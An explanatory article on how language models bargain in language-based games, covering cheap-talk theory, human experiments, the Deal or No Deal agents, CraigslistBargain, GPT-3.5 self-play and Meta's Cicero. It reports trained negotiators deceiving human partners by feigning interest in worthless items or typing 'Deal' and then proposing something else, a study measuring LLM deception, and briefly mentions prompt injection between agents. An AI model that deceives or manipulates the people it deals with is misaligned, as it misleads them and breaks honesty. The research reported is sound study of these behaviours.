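# Language-based games: how language models bargain and negotiate through conversation

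## Games played through messages, and how a language model is made a player

In a language-based game, players can send free-text messages as moves, and these messages can change the outcome. Examples include haggling over a used bicycle and playing a board game in which players form alliances before they move their pieces. The players can usually also take a formal action, such as accepting a price, but they reach that point by making offers, arguing, promising and sometimes lying. Economists have long studied such situations, partly with mathematical models that reduce the talk to a few symbols and partly with experiments on paid volunteers. Researchers now also use large language models as players. A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives, and with some additional software it can take part in a negotiation. In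 *GLEE*, a benchmark of two-player language-based games, Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024) ask whether such players behave rationally, whether they reach efficient and fair outcomes, and what the language itself contributes. Researchers can also ask whether the players deceive each other, but that question first requires careful definitions.

### From a table of moves to a conversation

Game theory usually begins with a table that lists every move in advance. Suppose the seller of a used bicycle will accept no less than 40, and the buyer will pay no more than 70. These limits are their reservation prices. To keep the table small, suppose also that the seller can ask only 50 or 60 and the buyer sets a ceiling of 50 or 60. The bicycle sells at the asking price if that price is no higher than the ceiling. Each cell shows the seller's payoff (the number that scores her result), then the buyer's.

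| | Buyer's ceiling is 50 | Buyer's ceiling is 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller asks 50 | 10, 20 | 10, 20 |
| Seller asks 60 | 0, 0 | 20, 10 |

Two of these cells are equilibria, meaning sets of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. In one, the seller asks 50 and the buyer will pay at most 50. In the other, both figures are 60. The seller prefers the sale at 60 and the buyer prefers 50, but if both hold out, there is no sale. The table doesn't determine which of these outcomes will occur, and a real buyer and seller would talk about it.

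When players can talk, they have too many possible moves to list. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, a survey of the theory for economists, remark that "say something" is already a choice from a very large set, which includes every reasonably short utterance in English. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces, or tokens, has about 10^94 possible messages of twenty tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still far too numerous to put in a table, so researchers either limit players to a handful of permitted messages or let them use the full language and observe what they do.

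Moves in a payoff table also have fixed consequences, whereas the effect of a sentence depends on who hears it. "I can't go below 60" may lead one buyer to offer 60 and another, who takes it for an opening bluff, to offer 45. Shapira and colleagues give the example of a business partner who proposes a 40-60 split, either crediting the other side's expertise or mentioning the resources already invested. The other partner may well react differently to the two versions, even though the split is the same.

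Finally, only some sentences commit the speaker. A binding offer is a proposal that becomes the deal if the other side accepts it. "I'll sell it to you for 60" can be a binding offer if the rules allow it, while "I could imagine something around 60" doesn't commit the speaker. People tell the two apart by tone and custom, but a game with a score needs an explicit rule to distinguish them.

### What there is to win

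At a price of 60, the seller gains 60 − 40 = 20 and the buyer gains 70 − 60 = 10. At any price p, the seller gains p − 40 and the buyer gains 70 − p, which add up to 30. This total is the surplus created by a deal, and it equals the buyer's reservation price (70) minus the seller's (40). The price determines how the two split it. Without a deal, both get nothing.

A deal is efficient if no other deal would make one party better off without making the other worse off. Every price from 40 to 70 is efficient, even 41, which few people would consider fair. The only inefficient result is no sale. Shapira and colleagues therefore score the efficiency of a single negotiation as 1 if the good ends up with the side that values it more, and 0 otherwise.

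When price is the only topic, the players can do little beyond claiming value, which means trying to get a larger part of the 30. To create value, they need a second topic. Suppose the seller could fit new brakes at a cost to her of 5, and the buyer would value them at 15. The surplus is now 40. A sale at 68 with new brakes gives the seller 68 − 40 − 5 = 23 and the buyer 70 + 15 − 68 = 17. Both do better than in the plain sale at 60, so the plain sale is no longer efficient. To find the better deal, someone has to bring up the brakes. But a buyer who reveals that good brakes are worth 15 to him gives the seller a reason to charge 14 for them, which is why negotiators who could gain from openness often hold back.

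The difficulty comes from private information. The seller knows her own limit is 40 but can only guess at the buyer's 70, and the buyer can only guess at hers. Each is tempted to act as if their limit were tighter than it is, and when both do, they can miss a sale that would have benefited both. Under some conditions, no set of rules can entirely prevent this. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser (2026) argue in *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade* that earlier work gives no satisfactory answer to how a seller in this position should sell. They point out that a seller who just works out the best menu of offers for her own costs wastes the advantage of being the only one who knows those costs.

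### Why cheap talk may inform, or may not

Most of what the two say to each other is cheap talk, meaning messages that have no direct effect on payoffs, bind nobody and cannot be verified. These messages can still affect payoffs indirectly, because listeners act on what they hear. Farrell and Rabin therefore think that calling them worthless rests on a verbal confusion. A speaker who would suffer from the listener's mistake has a reason to be truthful.

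In their example, a firm called Rayco wants to hire Sally for one of two jobs without knowing her ability. If Sally would enjoy the demanding job when she is capable and be miserable in it when she isn't, she tells the truth and Rayco believes her. But if the demanding job is better paid and Sally wants it whatever her ability, she would say "my ability is high" in either case, and Rayco learns nothing from it. The bicycle seller's "my lowest price is 60" closely resembles this second case, since a seller who would accept 40 would also want the buyer to believe it.

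*Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) analyzes a game between a sender and a receiver whose interests only partly align. The sender, who is better informed, sends a message, and the receiver acts on it. Sobel and Crawford showed that in equilibrium the sender in effect divides the range of possible truths into intervals and reports only which interval contains the truth.

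A small calculation shows why vague messages can be credible when precise ones are not. Suppose Sally's ability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Rayco acts on the average ability that fits her message, and Sally wants Rayco's estimate to be as close as possible to 10 points above her true ability. Exact numbers fail because Sally would add 10, Rayco would subtract 10, and Sally would then add 20. But two words can work if "modest" means below 30 and "strong" means above 30. Rayco then acts as if her ability were 15 or 65. If Sally's ability is exactly 30, she would like to pass for 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so she does not care which word she uses. Below 30 she does better with "modest", and above 30 she does better with "strong". She can lie but gains nothing by it, because the other word would move Rayco's estimate too far from the one she wants. In general,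 the dividing line is 50 minus twice the number of points by which Sally would like to exaggerate. If she would like to exaggerate by 25 points, the line falls to zero, so she always says "strong" and Rayco learns nothing from her message.

Communication can also fail when both sides would gain from the truth. If Rayco ignores everything Sally says, she may as well talk at random, and if she talks at random, Rayco is right to ignore her. Theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one. Farrell and Rabin consider it absurd for people who share a language, because such people start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. A language model probably also starts from the usual meanings, since it learned from text that people wrote, but experiments are needed to show whether it then takes the speaker's motives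 into account.

Promises and threats raise a further problem, because they concern what the speaker will do later. Farrell and Rabin propose two tests. A message is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true, and self-committing if being believed gives the speaker a reason to carry it out. "I'm going to the restaurant on the corner", said to a friend the speaker hopes to eat with, passes both. "Pay me 60 today and I'll bring the bicycle tomorrow", said by a stranger the buyer will never deal with again, fails both, because even a dishonest seller wants the buyer to believe it, and once paid, the seller has no selfish reason to bring the bicycle.

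Real sellers sometimes convey information at no cost. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, examined millions of online bargaining exchanges and found that items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8 to 12 per cent lower than others but were 15 to 25 per cent more likely to sell. They suggest that some sellers use a round number to signal that they will accept less in order to sell faster. A patient seller has no reason to imitate them, because she would get lower offers and benefit little from a faster sale. Sellers of houses and goods at auction also routinely name non-binding prices. In a laboratory study, *Competition modulates buyers’ reaction to sellers’ cheap talk*, Onderstal, Shalvi and Soraperra (2023) found that most of the known effects of such requests, including the first number's influence on the final price, persist when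 there is competition.

### What people did when they could talk

Experiments with people provide a standard of comparison for the models. *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford, 1998) reviews several experiments by Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross in which pairs of subjects could announce their plans before choosing. In one game, the battle of the sexes, there are two good outcomes and each player prefers a different one, as in the bicycle table. In another, the stag hunt, both players do best by hunting a stag together, but each is safer hunting rabbits alone. The figures are the share of pairs that coordinated, which in the stag hunt means that both hunted the stag.

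| | No messages | One player speaks | Both speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes | 41% | 95% | 55% |
| Stag hunt | almost none | 53% | 90% |

Whether it is better for one player or both to send messages depends on the game. When the players prefer different outcomes, one speaker works better, because a single speaker names an outcome and nearly always gets it, while two speakers mostly name different ones. In the stag hunt, the players agree on the goal but need reassurance from each other, so it works better when both speak.

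Those subjects knew each other's payoffs. Valley, Thompson and colleagues (2002), in *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games*, studied the harder situation of the bicycle sale, in which each side has a private value. They used a double auction, in which each side submits one price and a trade takes place if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask. Suppose a seller who would accept as little as 40 asks 58, and a buyer who would pay up to 70 bids 56. Both have shaded their offers sensibly, but the bid is 2 below the ask, so they don't trade and lose a surplus of 30. In theory, some losses of this sort will occur in every equilibrium, whether or not the two sides can talk.

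The experiment compared bargaining without communication to bargaining after written messages or a face-to-face conversation. Pairs that communicated got more of the available gains than any equilibrium allows, and face-to-face talk helped most. Valley and colleagues attribute this to what they call dyadic strategies, in which the two parties agreed on a single price that reflected both valuations and then both submitted it. In the bicycle sale, that price might be 55, halfway between 40 and 70.

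To reach 55 honestly, each must reveal something that a ruthless partner could exploit. Farrell and Rabin, commenting on an earlier version of the study, concluded that some people tell the truth despite incentives to lie. According to Crawford, the experimenters themselves concluded that such talk may not be "cheap talk", even when it is anonymous and written. McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman ran the same three arrangements (no talk, written messages, face to face) with simultaneous offers, and examined disclosure and reciprocity as possible mechanisms. These findings make the human benchmark slightly awkward, because a language model that does as well as people here may be bargaining well, or may have learned from human writing the candour that makes people do better than theory predicts.

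### How a model becomes a player

A language model on its own has no role, nothing to trade and no memory of the last offer, so the experimenter supplies these through text and software. The model together with its prompt, memory and software is usually called an agent.

The first step in making a language model a player is a prompt that assigns its role and private value, such as "You are selling a used bicycle. Any price below 40 is a loss to you. Get as much as you can." The other player, often a second copy of the same model, receives a prompt that gives the buyer's limit of 70. The software must keep the two prompts separate, because a seller whose prompt contained the buyer's limit would be playing a different game.

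At each turn the software gives the model its prompt again, followed by the transcript so far, and the model generates the next message. Some designs let the model first write reasoning that the other side never sees. The model picks its words partly at random, so the same seller in the same position may say 65 in one run and 58 in the next, and a single game proves very little. The other side's messages appear in the same text as the experimenter's instructions, so a buyer can try to write something that the seller's model will treat as an instruction, a trick known as prompt injection.

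Next the software has to work out whether anyone has made an offer. It can use a parser, a program (or another language model) that reads the message and extracts the price. This keeps the conversation natural, but the parser can make mistakes. For example, "60 would be robbery, but at 50 we could talk" contains two prices and perhaps no offer. Alternatively, the model can enter a price, "accept" or "reject" in one field and write whatever it likes in another. This makes the offer clear, but the two fields can disagree. If the message is "fine, 55 then" and the price field contains 60, the game needs a rule for which one counts, and a seller could exploit a buyer who reads only the message.

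A stopping rule ends the game when a player accepts an offer or walks out, or after a fixed number of turns. This rule affects how the players bargain. If both sides know that the tenth offer is the last, whoever makes it can name a price just inside the other's limit, and the other must then accept it or get no deal. Shapira and colleagues therefore vary the number of rounds and whether the players know that number, along with what each player knows about the other and whether messages may use free language.

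Then the software computes the score, p − 40 for the seller and 70 − p for the buyer. A model occasionally agrees to sell at 35, and the averages depend on whether the experimenter blocks such a deal or records a payoff of −5. Two studies of how well a model negotiates may differ on all of these points, so it helps to check the rules before comparing their results.

### What a payoff means to a model

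Crawford explains that experimenters control what human subjects want by paying them according to their payoffs, in cash or in chances of winning a prize. To keep out other motives, experimenters usually have subjects communicate through computers or passed notes rather than face to face. This control is imperfect, as the candour of Valley's subjects suggests, but subjects who bargain badly still go home with less money.

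The model's only reason to seek a high price is a sentence in its prompt. It gains nothing by selling at 69 and loses nothing by selling at 41, and the game doesn't change it unless somebody trains it on the results. Its score therefore reflects both how far it follows the instruction to seek a high price and how skilfully it bargains. If a model sells the bicycle at 45, it may have bargained poorly, or it may have treated the buyer as another person to help, as its training as an obliging assistant would lead one to expect.

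An experimenter can partly separate a model's bargaining ability from its interpretation of the task by changing only the instruction. If a model that sold for 45 gets 62 when the prompt insists on the highest possible price, then it could bargain all along, and the 45 reflected how it interpreted the task. The experimenter can also vary the stakes. Shapira and colleagues ran their games with sums on the scale of a hundred, ten thousand and a million. A perfectly rational player would play the same way at all three scales, but they take it as evident that the amount affects how people and models play.

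Reinforcement learning, by contrast, uses the payoff to change the model directly. Software runs many games, computes the score after each and adjusts the model so that whatever scored well becomes more likely. One can still doubt that the model "wants" a payoff of 69, but this matters less in practice because the training selects for behaviour that gets it.

### Secrecy, bluff, misrepresentation and manipulation

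A seller who wants 60 for something she would sell for 40 can keep the buyer from learning the truth in several ways, and writers on negotiation do not use consistent terms for them. The definitions below distinguish these ways by what the seller asserts and how her message affects the buyer.

Withholding means keeping information secret, as when a seller says, "I'd rather not tell you my lowest price." The buyer doesn't learn the price but knows the seller is keeping it back, so the buyer isn't led to believe anything false. A player that never withheld information would be a poor agent for whoever it bargains for.

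A bluff encourages a false belief without stating anything false. A seller who says "My price is 68, take it or leave it as you please" accurately states her asking price, but she wants the buyer to think the lowest price she would accept is not far below 68. Most buyers expect this and give it less weight.

Misrepresentation is a false statement about one's own values, limits or intentions, such as "I can't accept anything under 60" from a seller who would accept less. People would ordinarily call that a bluff too, as they would "refuse 60 and I'll keep the bicycle" from a seller who wouldn't keep it. But both are false statements, which makes it possible to check them.

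Manipulation means influencing the other side through deception, pressure or exploiting a weakness, rather than through a better offer or a true reason. A lie that works on the buyer is one form, but manipulation does not require a lie. A seller might say, "You said it's for your son's birthday tomorrow; do you really want to go home with nothing?" This may contain nothing false, but it works by making the buyer feel guilty.

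An experimenter can check what the seller says about her limit against the prompt, which sets it at 40, while a bystander to a human negotiation has no such record. Statements of intention are harder to check because no record exists of what the model would have done. But if the seller threatens to keep the bicycle, the experimenter can restart the game from that point many times, have the buyer offer 55, and count how often she sells. If a sentence seems manipulative, the experimenter can rerun the game without it and measure how much the price changes. This shows how much effect the sentence had, but whether it worked by giving a good reason or by applying pressure is still a judgement on which careful readers may disagree.

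## Deal or No Deal: negotiators trained on human dialogue

In 2017 there were no ready-made chatbots that could negotiate when given a role and a price limit, so researchers had to train a negotiator from scratch. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) at Facebook's AI laboratory trained small neural networks that learned all their English from a few thousand chats between strangers. Researchers still use the paper's negotiation game, though the networks are long obsolete.

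### The game and its score

Two players see the same pool of five to seven items, made up of books, hats and balls. Each also sees private point values for the items, which differ between the players. The whole pool is worth exactly 10 points to each player, and every type of item has value to at least one of them. At least one type has value to both, so they can't both score 10.

The players chat freely until one of them signals that they have a deal. Each then separately enters who gets what. If the entries match, each player scores the value of the items received, and if they conflict, both score 0. Both also score 0 if they give up, which they may do after ten turns. The chat is not binding, so a player who has typed "deal" can still enter a different division.

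Suppose the pool holds 3 books, 2 hats and 1 ball.

| | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Each book | 1 | 2 |
| Each hat | 3 | 0 |
| The ball | 1 | 4 |

If A takes the hats and B takes the rest, A gets 2 × 3 = 6 and B gets 3 × 2 + 4 = 10. This deal is efficient, because A could only gain by taking something that B values. The deal in which A also gets two books is efficient too, and gives A 8 and B 6. The players' interests conflict over the books but not over the hats, and neither player knows this at the start.

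B can profit from A's ignorance. If she admits that the hats are worthless to her, A can reply that giving them up loses her no points and ask for two books as well. So she first asks for the hats and the ball. When A objects that he needs the hats, she pretends to give them up reluctantly and asks for all the books in return. She ends up with 10 points instead of 6, and A may think he has won a concession. Her request for the hats is a bluff, but it would be misrepresentation if she said, "The hats are worth a lot to me."

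Lewis and colleagues paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to play the game, and collected 5,808 dialogues from 2,236 scenarios. Pairs reached a deal 80 per cent of the time, averaged 6.0 points each, and found an efficient division in 77 per cent of their deals. The workers may not have been trying very hard. According to Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, they got a flat fee per dialogue and a bonus only for a perfect score, so they could earn more by rushing through many games than by fighting for points.

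### Imitation, practice and looking ahead

The first model imitated people. Given the item counts and one player's values, it learned to predict the chat word by word, including the partner's words. A separate part of the network read the finished chat and entered the division of items. The model wrote fluent messages (76 per cent of them copied word for word from the training data) but compromised too readily. It had learned to predict what a person would probably say next, which often differs from what would earn the most points.

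Lewis and colleagues then used reinforcement learning. One copy of the imitation model, the learner, practised against another copy that they kept fixed. After each game, the adjustment for word number t, in a dialogue of T words, has the weight

γ^(T − t) × (r − μ)

where r is the score, μ is the running average of earlier scores, and γ is 0.95. If the average so far is 6 and a game brings 10, the last word gets a weight of 4 and a word twenty places earlier gets about 1.4, so both become more probable in similar positions. A game that ends without a deal gives the last word a weight of −6. The formula credits every word the learner wrote in a successful game, useful or not, so the effective sentences stand out only after many games. The researchers ran 4,086.

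The other method, dialogue rollouts, changes how a model picks its next message. The model drafts ten candidate messages and simulates five complete continuations of the conversation for each, writing both players' lines and calculating the final score. It then averages each candidate's scores, giving less weight to deals that the partner might enter differently, and sends the candidate with the highest average.

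Suppose B has an offer worth 6 points. Replying "deal" yields 6 in every simulation. Holding out for the ball and all the books might yield 10, 10, 10, 8 and 0 in five simulations, an average of 7.6, so B holds out. The imitation model alone would tend to accept, because there are few ways to say yes but many ways to word a counter-offer, so each wording has a low probability. In both of these 2017 methods, the simulated partner was the imitation model, which tended to concede. Cicero, Meta's later player of the board game Diplomacy, also combined planning with dialogue.

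### Better than the practice partner, less good with people

The table gives average points, first the model's and then its partner's, with failed negotiations counted as 0.

| Model | Against the imitation model | Deals | Against people | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 88% | 4.7 to 5.8 | 77% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 90% | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67% |
| Rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 93% | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72% |
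| Both | 8.3 to 4.2 | 94% | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57% |

Reinforcement learning and rollouts together raised the score against the imitation model from 5.4 to 8.3. With people, the combined model outscored its partners, but more than four in ten negotiations ended without a deal, and its average of 4.6 points was no improvement on the 4.7 of plain imitation. Lewis and colleagues write that pursuing the goal also beat imitation with people, which is true of rollouts alone but not of reinforcement learning alone. Facebook announced that its best agent had matched human negotiators. That is fair if the agent is compared with its partners in the same conversations, but people negotiating with each other had averaged 6.0 points each.

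The trained models tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn. The imitation model usually gave in, whereas people often preferred to score 0 points. The trained models also learned to open messages with "Deal" and then propose something else. Lewis and colleagues suggest that this trick seemed to work in simulation because, in the human chats, agreement mostly came at the end and the partner rarely kept bargaining afterwards. Human partners found it frustrating. The researchers had told them they were talking to other people, and few seemed to notice that they weren't.

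### Did the models learn to deceive?

In one game, four books and a ball were worth nothing to the combined model, and two hats were worth 5 points each. The model offered its human partner the ball and asked for everything else. When the partner refused, the model asked for only the hats. The partner agreed, and the model scored 10 to the partner's 6. Lewis and colleagues found "numerous" cases of models feigning interest in worthless items, though they give no count. They concluded that their agents had learned to deceive without anyone designing them to, and described deceit as a skill that requires hypothesising what the other side believes.

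The method can produce this behaviour simply because a large first demand followed by a smaller one scored well in practice or in simulation. The opening offer was also at most a bluff. A better test would replay the opening with the books worth something to the model. If the model demanded them just as often, the demand would be a habit that had little to do with hiding their value.

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure deception in this game and three other tasks by its effect on the listener. The researchers had a language model estimate the listener's beliefs before and after the conversation, then calculated how far the conversation had moved those beliefs from the truth. Over the four tasks, this measure correlated better with human ratings of deceptiveness than a count of false statements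 did (0.79 against 0.61). On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.48 in Deal or No Deal without any instruction to deceive, and the smaller Llama 3.1 model scored 0.33. After training to follow instructions, the smaller Llama model's score fell to 0.16 and the larger one's stayed at 0.31. These figures don't support the researchers' claim that such training often makes models more deceptive in this game. Telling models to maximise their own points made them less misleading here, so a selfish goal doesn't always lead to deception.

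### The language that drifted, and the shutdown that didn't happen

Lewis and colleagues kept the practice partner fixed because the conversations moved away from English when they let both models learn. The reward depends only on the deal, so a garbled phrase earns as many points as a grammatical one if both copies respond to it in the same way. When both copies are learning, they can adapt to each other's garbled phrases, and the score doesn't penalize them for it. Fortune (2026) gives the example "i i can i i i everything else", which meant roughly that the speaker would have three items and the other player the rest.

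The researchers limited the drift in two ways. They kept the partner model fixed, so it continued to respond as a model of human English would, and they gave the learner one update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement updates. Some drift remained, since the trained model still predicted human messages slightly less well than the imitation model did.

The paper described all this in June 2017, and the World Economic Forum's *A Facebook chatbot recently created its own non-human language* (2017) mentioned the adjustment that month. Later that summer, newspapers reported that Facebook had shut the system down because the bots had invented a language, and many implied that the researchers had acted out of fear. In early August, *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI After Bots Invent Own Language Unfolded* (Sneha, 2017) reported that Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers,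 had publicly denied the story. Fortune also calls it untrue. It says the researchers wanted bots that could negotiate with humans and had no use for a private language, so they changed the settings and continued their work.

### Choosing the move separately from the words

Drift happens partly because the same network settings control both what the model proposes and how it phrases it, so rewarding a good proposal also changes the phrasing. Yarats and Lewis (2017) separated the two in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*. Their model first picks one of 50 codes and then writes a message to fit it. It learned the codes by predicting how the conversation would continue, so "i want the hat" could share a code with a longer message that asks for the hat and gives away the rest. Reinforcement learning then adjusted only the choice of code. The share of dialogues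 with an exactly repeated message fell from 12 per cent to 1 per cent. With rollouts, the new model scored 7.45 against people, compared with 6.99 for the older word-by-word design.

*Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, by He, Chen and colleagues at Stanford (2018), explicitly separates choosing a move from wording it. A parser reduces each incoming message to a simple move, such as propose(price=150). A manager uses only these moves and the scenario to choose a reply, such as counter(price=245). A generator then finds a suitable sentence from a human dialogue and fills in the price.

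He and colleagues also thought that books, hats and balls led to dull conversation. Their dataset, CraigslistBargain, contains 6,682 dialogues in which one person tries to sell another an item from a real online advertisement. Both see the listed price, and the buyer has a private target of 50, 70 or 90 per cent of it. In one dialogue, over a ten-year-old television listed at $275, the buyer has a target of $192 and offers $150. The seller counters with $245 and free delivery, and they settle on $225, delivered. The score is based only on price. The buyer scores 1 at the target price, the seller scores 1 at the listed price, and both score 0 at the midpoint of $233.50, so this buyer gets about 0.2 and the seller about −0.2. People could create value by negotiating over delivery, but a model trained on this score is not rewarded for doing so.

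Workers then bargained with the systems and rated from 1 to 5 how reasonably human they seemed. The score column evidently leaves out failed negotiations, which counted as −1 in training.

| System on CraigslistBargain | Human-likeness | Score | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | −0.07 | 91% |
| Imitation, word by word | 3.0 | −0.32 | 75% |
| Imitation of moves | 3.3 | 0.06 | 84% |
| Imitation of moves, hand-written price rules | 3.6 | 0.23 | 75% |
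| Reinforcement learning on words | 1.7 | 1.00 | 31% |
| Reinforcement learning on moves | 2.8 | 1.00 | 22% |

Reinforcement learning on words degraded the language so badly that three sentences made up 82 per cent of everything the system wrote. Training on moves kept the messages readable, but that system was at least as stubborn and closed even fewer deals. If each failure counts as −1, it averages −0.56, while the system with hand-written rules, which splits the difference when it makes a counter-offer, averages about −0.08. He and colleagues blame the practice partner, which again gave in after a few turns of insistence. Even when strategy is separated from wording, it still depends on the partner the model practises against.

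### The same game with a modern language model

Liao and colleagues brought the game back with GPT-3.5, a model that already wrote good English and needed no human negotiations to start from. They also varied what the players wanted. If X is the value of a player's own items and Y the value of the partner's, that player's reward is

X + λY

Setting λ = 0 gives the original, mixed game. With λ = 1, the game is cooperative and both players receive the joint total. With λ = −1, it is competitive and each player receives their own score minus the other's. The deal that gave A 6 points and B 10 is therefore worth 6 to A and 10 to B in the mixed game, 16 to each in the cooperative game, and −4 to A and 4 to B in the competitive game.

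In each round of training, two copies of the model played 500 games. The researchers kept the dialogues with above-average rewards, trained the model to imitate those, and repeated this for up to ten rounds. They then had 60 crowdworkers, paid mainly for each point they earned, play the mixed and cooperative games against the models.

| | Score in self-play | Score with people | Deals with people |
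|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed game | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 | 13% → 77% |
| Cooperative game | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 | 33% → 64% |

These gains are weak evidence of better bargaining, because the model mainly learned to follow the rules and finish games. Before training, GPT-3.5 invented items, broke the format and contradicted itself, and two copies agreed in only 7 per cent of games. GPT-4 scored 4.3 in the mixed game without any training. When Liao and colleagues excluded failed games with people, more training was no longer linked to higher scores in the mixed game. Inconsistent messages also fell, from 27 to 6 per cent in the mixed game. Liao and colleagues contrast this with the deception that Lewis's team reported, but their count combines lies about point values with impossible and contradictory proposals, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from greater honesty.

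In early trials of the competitive game, about 95 per cent of games with people ended without agreement. A player who would score lower than the other does better to refuse a deal, so two careful players could agree only on a tie, which gives both 0. With few rewarding games to learn from, the model adopted the odd convention of entering the items that the other player should receive. Two copies of the model that both do this still produce compatible entries. But when a person who has agreed to take the hats enters the hats, the model enters them too, and both score 0.

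This is language drift again, in the entries instead of the words, and it points to a more general weakness of self-play. In a two-player game of pure conflict, self-play can in theory find a strategy that is safe against any opponent, although this experiment fell well short of that. Self-play has no such guarantee when the players' interests partly align, because a good result depends on both players expecting the same thing. In the bicycle table, a seller who has practised with buyers willing to pay 60 will ask 60. If she then meets buyers who have settled on 50, she sells nothing, even though each side's price is part of a good equilibrium.

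In the mixed and cooperative games, ten rounds of training mostly avoided this problem. Liao and colleagues suggest that the training may have been too short for the copies to over-adapt to each other, or that a model trained on many people's writing already resembles a varied set of partners. Researchers have since turned to reinforcement learning with newer models. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) compares several self-play methods on games that include trading resources, and *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains a bargaining model by rewarding it for its economic results.

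In the 2024 experiment, however, cooperative scores with people peaked before the tenth round and then fell. In another run of the mixed game, the researchers first trained GPT-3.5 on games that GPT-4 had played, and then began self-play. Between the second and third rounds, the model's score against itself barely moved, from 5.8 to 5.6, while its score with people dropped from 5.8 to 3.6, a decline that the self-play score alone would not have revealed.

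## Cicero: talk and planning in the board game Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game set in Europe just before the First World War. Unlike the negotiators in Deal or No Deal, who bargained with one partner over one division of items, each Diplomacy player bargains with six others over many turns and can break promises. In 2022 Meta entered an agent called Cicero in an online Diplomacy league, where it outscored most of its human opponents. Researchers have since disagreed about how honest Cicero was and whether its conversation contributed much to its success.

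### Promises that nobody can enforce

Seven players each control one power: Austria-Hungary, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) describes a board of 75 provinces, 34 with a supply centre. Each power starts with three or four centres, and the number it holds determines how many armies and fleets it can keep. Whoever captures 18 centres wins. Otherwise, the survivors can agree on a draw, or the game stops at a turn limit and the players score according to their centres.

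Each turn begins with private conversations between pairs of players. Then all players submit one order for each of their units at the same time. According to Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025), a unit can hold its position, move to an adjacent space, support another unit or, if it is a fleet, carry an army across the sea. Each unit has a strength of 1, each valid support adds 1, and the stronger side wins a conflict, with no dice involved.

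If a German army attacks a French one alone, the strengths are 1 to 1 and the attack fails. If an Italian unit nearby supports the attack, Germany wins by 2 to 1. Italy's support can therefore win Germany a province, but the promise "I'll support you" is cheap talk. It isn't self-signaling by Farrell and Rabin's test, because Italy wants Germany to believe it even if Italy is about to attack Germany. Italy's main reason to keep its word is that it will need allies again next turn. The agents in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* had an easier task, since they could settle joint plans through binding contracts.

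Talk still seems to matter in games between people. Li and colleagues had a language model label eight tactics, such as discussing moves, building rapport and apologizing, in about 4,000 of these games. Players who used any of the eight tended to gain centres that year, and the link was strongest for talk about concrete moves (a correlation of 0.24). Eventual winners also used more of these tactics than losers with the same number of centres, so it is less likely that the link exists only because players who are doing well have more to discuss.

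### How Cicero gets from the board to a message

An agent that practises only with copies of itself may not play well with human partners, a problem that also arose later in Liao's self-play experiment. Cicero's designers had faced it with an earlier self-play agent, which was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy but did badly in games with several people, even without chat. They therefore built Cicero around records of 125,261 online games, of which 40,408 included chat, with nearly 13 million messages (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*).

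Cicero begins by predicting what the other players will do. A network that imitates people takes the board, the recent moves and a conversation as input, then assigns a probability to each set of orders a player might submit. These probabilities, called the anchor policy, are a poor guide on their own because the network can pick up accidental links between phrases and moves, and because the other player may be lying.

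A planning method called piKL corrects the predictions. It assumes that each player i tries to maximise

U_i(π_i, π_−i) = u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ D_KL(π_i ‖ τ_i)

Here π_i is the player's policy, which gives the probability of each set of orders, and π_−i is everyone else's policies. The term u_i is the expected value of the resulting position, which Cicero estimates with a network trained by self-play. The anchor policy is τ_i. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how far π_i departs from τ_i. It is zero if the two are identical and grows large if π_i relies on orders that people almost never give. λ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the anchor.

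If the other players' policies stay fixed, the best policy chooses each action a with probability proportional to τ_i(a) × exp(u_i(a)/λ). Suppose England has promised to withdraw. The anchor policy, which takes the promise into account, gives an 80 per cent chance of withdrawing and a 20 per cent chance of attacking, but withdrawing is worth 0.3 to England and attacking is worth 0.4.

| λ | England withdraws | England attacks |
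|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.02 | 3% | 97% |

When λ is large, Cicero predicts that England will act as people usually do after such a promise, and when λ is small, that England will make whatever move benefits it most. Cicero gives less weight to a promise when breaking it would benefit the player who made it, and it has no separate lie detector during play.

England's best move depends on what the others do, so piKL works in rounds. In round t, it computes an improved policy for each player against the current average policies, then adds it to that player's average with a weight of 1/t. The averages converge to an equilibrium of the game with the modified payoffs. When modeling each rival, Cicero uses only its own conversation with that rival, so the calculation doesn't assume that a player knows about an attack Cicero and an ally are about to make on them.

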